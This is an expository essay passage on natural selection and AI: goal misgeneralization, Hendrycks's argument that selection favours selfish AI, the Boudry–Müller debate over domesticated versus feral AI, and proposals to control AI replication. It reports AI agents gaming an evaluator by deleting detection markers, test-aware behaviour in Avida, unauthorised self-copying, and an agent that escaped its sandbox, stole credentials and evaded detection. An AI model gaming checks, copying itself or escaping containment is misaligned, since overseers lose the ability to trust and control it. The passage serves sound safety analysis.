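The comments on the essay show how hard it is to say what human evolution selected for. The essay measures success by the number of copies of human genes. One commenter suggests total body mass, a measure on which only cattle outrank humans. Others argue that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if the whole population shrinks.

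Suppose a share p of a population carries a certain gene. Individuals without it have 1.1 − 0.3p offspring on average, and carriers have 10% more than that, so the gene spreads. Once everyone has it, the average is 0.88 offspring, and the population shrinks by 12% per generation. The gene has succeeded by relative frequency while driving the species toward extinction. The essay argues in response that selection between groups and species works against such genes. The critics answer that such selection is much weaker than selection within a species.

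A more basic reply is that fitness is a measure of how well genes or organisms reproduce, not a target. Natural selection contains no representation of fitness and no plan to increase it, so people who use contraception are not disobeying anything. This is a good objection to saying that evolution wanted something and failed to get it, but the argument relies only on the observation that many generations of selection by reproductive success produced agents that do not aim at reproductive success.

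The objection is also weaker when a person writes the fitness function, because that person has a goal and others can read the function. It applies better to worlds with implicit fitness, such as PolyWorld.

#### Genes and gradient descent

The third premise is the hardest to defend. CuriousApe11, in *natural selection vs gradient descent*, points out that natural selection works on the brain's architecture, starting parameters and learning rules, whereas gradient descent adjusts a network's weights directly. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits and the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so the genome could not specify the strength of each one.

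The genome does not pass on what a brain learns. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) notes that several computer models of brain evolution pass learned weights directly from one generation to the next, and calls this Lamarckian, after the theory that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired. Human children have to learn for themselves, using whatever internal rewards they inherit.

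On this view, genes are more like a designer who writes a reward function than like gradient descent training a network. Human evolution, like the hungry-thirsty example, then shows that a reward chosen for its results can differ from fitness. It is much weaker evidence that a network trained on a given reward will come to pursue something else. Anyone using it that way would have to argue that the same pressures towards simple and useful proxies operate inside the network during training.

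The difference matters less for agents that evolutionary algorithms produce. Ackley and Littman's agents inherited their evaluations and learned from them, as animals do. Ordinary neuroevolution changes a network's weights, as gradient descent does, but can still produce a robot that follows a lamp.

Reinforcement learning provides more direct evidence about gradient descent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. This supports the concern about inner alignment without relying on an analogy to human evolution. But the network was small and the game was simple, and a habit of running to the right may not be a goal in the sense that Hubinger and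 co-authors meant.

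## The dispute over building advanced AI by selection

Evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence, so some researchers have proposed using it to build advanced AI. Others argue that selection already acts on commercial AI systems, whether or not anyone runs an evolutionary algorithm, and that it will favour traits that harm people.

### Three proposals

In his 2010 paper *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that if unguided evolution could produce human intelligence, people should eventually be able to produce intelligence too, perhaps by letting programs evolve in a simulated world. Selection there would favour the programs that reproduced most. Chalmers recognised that systems evolved this way would not be especially likely to defer to humans.

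One of his safeguards was to keep the virtual world closed. The programmers would give the agents no information about the outside and would study them before deciding whether to release any. Human goals would therefore enter through the rules of the world and the choice of which agents to release. But nobody could learn anything from a perfectly closed world. Once people can watch the agents, the agents' behaviour can influence those people, and an intelligent agent might work out how to get them to release it. Even the simple organisms in Avida evolved to behave differently during a test.

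Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) proposes an algorithm that generates AI. Most researchers work on separate components of intelligence, expecting someone to combine them later. Clune expects automated search to overtake this approach, much as learned features replaced hand-designed ones in image recognition. His algorithm would search for network architectures, learning methods and training environments together, and select whole learning systems by how well they learned. People would write the measure of learning and the rule for judging environments, but would not choose each task. The search could use evolution or another method, such as gradient descent.

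POET, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, is a small working example of the part that generates environments. It produced obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers while also improving the walkers' controllers. It kept a new course only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it favoured courses unlike earlier ones. It also tested walkers on each other's courses. Some walkers learned to cross courses that the same optimiser could not solve when it started on them directly. This shows that an algorithm can generate useful intermediate tasks for a walker in a two-dimensional world, but the claim that the approach could lead to general intelligence is an extrapolation.

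*Evolution and the Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason to learn from evolution. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are unknown. Reinforcement learning usually maximises expected reward in situations that the designer has specified, so an event outside that set has no effect on what the agent learns. Evolution maintains many different lineages, and when unforeseen events remove some of them, the survivors pass on the traits that helped them survive.

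Suppose one type of plant leaves three offspring in an ordinary year and none in a drought, while another leaves 1.5 in an ordinary year and one in a drought. If droughts come one year in ten, the first type averages 2.7 offspring per year and the second 1.45, but a single drought eliminates the first type. A designer who knew about droughts could include them in training, so the argument concerns events that nobody thought to include.

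In this scheme, agents would be selected for surviving in a changing world. An agent can survive without being useful, so human goals would affect selection only if people also chose among the survivors for usefulness. The argument is conceptual and does not show that evolved agents handle surprises better than trained ones in a fair comparison. Evolution also produces robustness by eliminating the lineages that fail, and such failures might be unacceptable in AI systems that run a hospital or a power grid.

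### What repeating evolution would require

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to repeat the evolution of nervous systems in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They assumed about 10²⁵ neurons, mostly in insects and other small animals, over a billion years. To finish in one year, a computer would have to simulate those neurons a billion times faster than real time. In a very detailed simulation, each neuron might need 10¹⁰ operations per second, which gives

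10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 10⁴⁴ operations per second

Their full range was 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending mainly on how detailed the simulation of each neuron must be. A data centre with a million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach 10²¹, or one ten-billionth of the lower figure. The Kempner Institute's populations of 60,000 agents are tiny by comparison.

An engineer might need much less computing power than this. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and much of what it produced, such as immune systems and digestion, is something a simulation could leave out. Nobody knows how much computing power this would save. But the estimate covers only nervous systems, and simulating the bodies and environments that shaped them could add a lot to it.

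Shulman and Bostrom also explain why even an exact copy of Earth's history might fail to produce intelligence. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in a trillion suitable planets. In a large enough universe it will still evolve somewhere, and everyone who wonders how likely it was will live on a planet where it did, so our own existence cannot rule out odds this low. At those odds, evolving intelligence again might take a trillion simulations, each the size of Earth's history.

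Evidence from other branches of life is less affected by this problem. Octopuses and crows evolved complex behaviour separately from our ancestors, and humans could have existed whether or not they did. Their abilities suggest that evolution can go from a simple nervous system to fairly flexible behaviour without extraordinary luck. But they share earlier ancestors with us, whose evolution may have been very unlikely, and no other lineage developed advanced technology.

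### Hendrycks's argument from competition

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks that selection will shape AI even if nobody tries to repeat evolution. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970:

- **Variation.** Individuals differ. There are many AI systems, and they do not all behave alike.
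- **Differential fitness.** Some variants survive and reproduce more than others. Companies keep using some AI systems and abandon others.
- **Heredity.** Offspring resemble their parents in the features that affect their success. Developers copy features of successful systems into new ones.

Hendrycks then argues that economic and military competition will push organisations to adopt the most effective AI agents and let them make more decisions. In his view, agents that deceive, seek power and have weak moral constraints will tend to win this competition, so developers will copy their features. As the agents become more capable than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

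He does not expect the usual causes of altruism in nature to prevent this. Animals may help relatives, or partners who can return the favour, but an AI is not related to humans and, once it is far more capable than they are, may need little from them. Under Hamilton's rule, rb > c, where r is relatedness, b the benefit to the recipient and c the cost to the helper, selection never favours costly help when r is zero, however large the benefit.

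Much of the dispute depends on what "selfish" means. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. Under this definition, an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable systems is selfish because it leaves people with less control over the systems' inner workings. The AI need not want influence, or anything else, and a customer might choose it simply because it works well.

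Lewontin's conditions are easy to satisfy, but they don't determine which traits will spread. The prediction that AI systems will become selfish also depends on the claim that selfish systems will compete better. Hendrycks supports that claim with economic reasoning and examples from biology, but he has no experiment in which competition between companies produced increasingly selfish AI systems over many generations.

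### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish two kinds of selection on "evolvable AI", their term for systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. In the breeder scenario, people choose the selection criteria and control which systems reproduce. In the ecosystem scenario, systems reproduce without human control, and the ones that persist and spread best become more common.

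Tierra is one of the paper's small-scale examples of an ecosystem, since its programs copied themselves without anyone choosing parents. Ray could turn off the computer, but nobody could shut down self-copying programs spread across the internet. According to a passage quoted by NeuroLogica Blog (2026), selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation, even in very simple systems." Tierra's parasites are good evidence for part of this claim. The idea that AI systems would do the same outside a laboratory is a prediction from such cases.

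Evolving AI could be dangerous without being more intelligent than people. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an article from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. Self-copying programs could also compete with people for resources such as electricity. They could evolve faster than animals because they could inherit what earlier versions had learned and design improvements instead of relying on chance mutations.

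The paper also describes risks in breeding AI. Farmers have controlled their animals' reproduction and bred them for traits such as milk production, which don't help them escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help a system deceive or evade them. As NeuroLogica Blog points out, people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend three kinds of intervention:

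- **Control replication.** AI systems should not be able to reproduce without human permission. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes the aim as centralised human control that is "absolute and complete".
- **Treat model variants as genetic material.** This includes fine-tuned models, merged models and adapters, which are small sets of added weights that change a model's behaviour. Each can pass on traits to later systems.
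- **Change the selection pressures.** Systems that deceive people or escape control should be less likely to be developed further or used.

The paper describes evolvable AI as a possible major transition in evolution, comparable to the origin of multicellular life. In *The evolution of AI* (Open Forum, 2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks accepts that such a transition could happen but doubts that current trends are evidence of one. AI systems are becoming more complex and working in teams, but he points out that similar changes occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution.

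#### A system between the two scenarios

Müller and colleagues think some current research is moving closer to the ecosystem scenario. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents, selects one, uses a language model to modify its code, and tests the new version on programming problems. Because the agents are programs, a better coding agent may also be better at modifying agents.

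The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees with this classification in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He points out that people chose the programming tests, and that performance on those tests largely determines which agents have offspring. No agent copies itself outside the experiment. By these criteria, the Darwin Gödel Machine is a breeder system.

Selection may still not produce what the breeder wants. In one experiment, researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used their tools. They added markers to the agents' output that let the evaluator detect such claims. One agent got a perfect score from the evaluator by removing the markers instead of solving the problem. The researchers noticed the exploit and reported it.

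### AI as a domesticated species

Boudry and another philosopher, Simon Friederich, had already replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of offspring, yet people have bred many to be obedient and gentle. A dog that attacks people may be killed or kept from breeding, so aggression lowers its reproductive success.

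Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction. Developers decide which AI systems to build, copy and release, so they can favour useful systems and discard those that seem selfish. A language model does not produce its own successor by competing with other models. If buyers copy an agent because it helps them, helping raises its reproductive success. The cost c in Hamilton's rule is then negative, so selection can favour helping even when relatedness r is zero.

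Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition can make a technology safer if the incentives are right. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and a serious accident can ruin a company's reputation. Regulation and liability add to the pressure. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although critics had expected competition to produce cheap, dangerous reactors. They acknowledge that AI has many more uses than a reactor and that its failures are harder to list in advance.

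AI development also differs from natural selection in how variations arise and spread. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, so lineages mix, and engineers make large, deliberate changes. Boudry and Friederich think this gives blind selection less influence. But deliberate variation can still lead to specification gaming, as it did when AlphaEvolve redefined list length. Engineers' foresight helps only if they can tell which changes serve their goal.

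The domestication argument is a strong reply to the claim that competition alone will give AI systems a drive to survive and dominate. It is weaker against Hendrycks's broader concern about influence. A company could deliberately choose an AI that is more profitable but harder to understand, and rely on it for more and more decisions. That would be domestication, yet people could still lose control. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people have bred fighting dogs and could build AI weapons.

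### What breeders can observe

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, object that breeders can judge an advanced AI only by its behaviour in tests and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that making an AI more controllable may make it less useful.

Suppose some agents take risky shortcuts that let them do more work. In each generation, developers make 20% more copies of these agents than of careful ones. The shortcuts cause a serious failure once in 10,000 tasks, and developers reject any agent that fails during a safety test of 1,000 tasks. The test catches only 9.5% of the risky agents, so the ratio of risky to careful agents grows by a factor of 1.2 × 0.905, or about 1.09, in each generation. If 1% of agents take shortcuts at first, half will do so after about 56 generations.

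With a test of 2,000 tasks, the factor falls to about 0.98 and the risky agents slowly disappear. Domestication can therefore work with an imperfect test, if the test removes risky agents faster than they multiply by being useful. Domestication becomes harder as failures get rarer or risky behaviour becomes more advantageous. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the corresponding ones for commercial AI.

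Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders have always selected on visible traits. They bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics, which shows that people can domesticate a species without knowing how it works. But breeders also made mistakes. Boudry and Friederich mention that new varieties of potato often turned out to be poisonous. Muir's hens are another warning, because a breeder who looked only at each hen's own record could have missed the harm a hen did to her cage-mates.

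#### Must a deceptive system already be selfish?

An intelligent AI might work out what its developers are selecting for and pretend to have those traits. Boudry and Friederich consider this objection close to circular, because an AI would hide its selfish aims only if it already had some. They add that a Darwinian explanation of those aims would require selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

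The Avida organisms that stopped replicating during tests suggest a way to avoid the circularity. They had no aims to hide, and opposing pressures from the test and the main population were enough to produce the behaviour. Boudry accepts that blind evolution can produce such deception without any intention.

Commercial AI could face a similar combination of pressures. A company might select a model for honesty, and then social media platforms might select variants that hold people's attention, while criminals select variants that evade filters. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that such later stages could bring back selfish traits. Boudry replies that people still do the selecting and that any harm comes from their intentions. This is a fair point about responsibility, but a variant that evades filters is dangerous regardless of who selects it.

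The two sides also disagree about existing models. Müller and colleagues think deception, whatever its origin, could give AI systems power over people. Boudry attributes apparent deception in language models to their training on human writing, which includes many stories about liars and rogue machines. He notes that companies retrain models that behave this way, so deception makes a model less likely to stay in use. But this applies only to deception the companies detect.

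Boudry also points out that chess programs became far better than people without becoming harder to control. This is good evidence that ability in one area does not create a desire to escape, but weak evidence about agents that can write code and use the internet, since a chess program only chooses moves.

### When control of reproduction fails

The two sides agree that self-copying AI in the wild would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich compare it to domestic animals going feral, escaping and breeding without human control. Natural selection could then favour systems that obtain computing power, avoid deletion and make more copies of themselves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such AI is getting closer, partly because anyone can copy and modify models whose weights are public. Boudry compares the many people who adapt these models to the thousands of farmers who domesticated crops without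 central direction. People adapting models may breed harmful systems, but these are not feral as long as people decide which ones to copy.

Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly prompted, or exploited security holes to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not result from evolution. For evolution to occur, the copies must also vary in ways that their own copies inherit and that affect how well they spread. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses reproduce without variation.

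A reader of *What Does AI Want?* cited a more recent incident as a counterexample to Boudry's optimism. An agent system running on OpenAI models broke out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the reader's account, it stole credentials and set up a swarm of short-lived sandboxes to evade detection. The reader considers this a form of self-preservation and replication. The incident is evidence that containment can fail, but not of feral evolution, which would require generations of agents competing to leave copies.

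Trying to remove feral systems could make the survivors harder to remove. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a defence deletes 99% of ordinary copies in each round, and the population then grows back to its former size. If one copy in a million has a heritable ability to evade the defence, about half will have it after three rounds. Antibiotic resistance spreads in the same way. If there were only 1,000 copies at the start, probably none would have the ability, so early containment might eliminate them all.

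Boudry expects a long contest between feral AI and those trying to eliminate it, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and that well-controlled AI could help with the defence. These points are somewhat reassuring, but Boudry also mentions early humans as an exception, since they were more intelligent than their prey and helped drive several large species to extinction. He answers that feral AI would have to compete with AI that people still controlled.

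Feral AI would also start out with traits that people had selected. A reader of Boudry's first essay points out that feral dogs remain friendlier to people than wolves because they descend from domestic animals. AI selected for helpfulness might likewise stay helpful for a while, though how long would depend on whether helpfulness still led to more copies.

### Keeping control of reproduction

Robots are easier to control because each new body has to be built. Agoston Eiben and colleagues proposed in *Robot Evolution* (2021) that evolving robots should reproduce only at a central facility, where 3D printers and automated assembly would make their offspring. Operators could count the robots, limit the number built each day and test each new robot before release. They could also stop evolution by shutting down production with a "kill switch".

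Restricting robot production to a factory with a kill switch would prevent robots from building more bodies in the wild. Their controllers could still evolve, as they do when robots running mEDEA exchange genotypes, so operators would have to control those exchanges too. Shutting down the factory would also leave existing robots running. AI that consists only of software has no factory to shut down, so a central authority would have to control access to the model's weights and to computers that can run it.

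In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators need a way to tell when a system requires such controls. They suggest checking five properties: whether the system can create copies or instances of itself, whether changes persist in later versions, how variations arise, what selects among them, and what the system can reach outside its own environment. Tierra has the first four but not the fifth. A language model with internet access has the fifth, but if it can't copy itself or preserve changes, it lacks much of the evolutionary loop.

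Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of how each system descends from earlier ones, including changes to its prompts, memory, tools and weights. They would also prohibit systems from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and require developers to test whether a system can still be shut down under unfamiliar conditions. The records could help, as Ofria's lineage tracking did in Avida, but they would not include a copy that escaped the recording system. Rana and Singh do not test whether their proposed rules would work.

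Boudry and Müller's group both support banning the release of self-replicating AI agents, one of the most important safeguards, but they disagree about how far other precautions should go. Müller and colleagues argue that uncertainty does not justify delaying precautions when the worst outcome could be the collapse of society. Boudry replies that excessive precaution also does harm, citing deaths from fossil-fuel pollution that he blames on opposition to nuclear power.

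### Control and open-endedness

Strict control may also remove one of the main reasons to use evolution, a conflict that Adrien Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman discuss in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020). An open-ended search keeps producing new kinds of things instead of stopping at a goal. It is valuable partly because it produces results that nobody could have predicted, but this also makes it hard to predict which results will be dangerous.

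The designer can restrict the environment, rule out certain behaviours or have people inspect each new agent, but any of these may also exclude useful discoveries. A rule that a six-legged robot must keep its feet on the ground would have prevented MAP-Elites from finding the gait in which the robot walked on its elbows. On Picbreeder, people who approved only promising pictures might have rejected the alien face that later evolved into a picture of a car.

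A designer can allow more freedom inside a simulation and be stricter about what leaves it. A simulated robot does no harm by flipping onto its back, and someone can decide later whether a real robot should do the same. Chalmers proposed this separation of exploration from release for his virtual world. But as the agents' abilities become larger and stranger, the people deciding on release have more to discover through testing. If they release only agents whose behaviour they understand, they will have to reject more of the useful ones.
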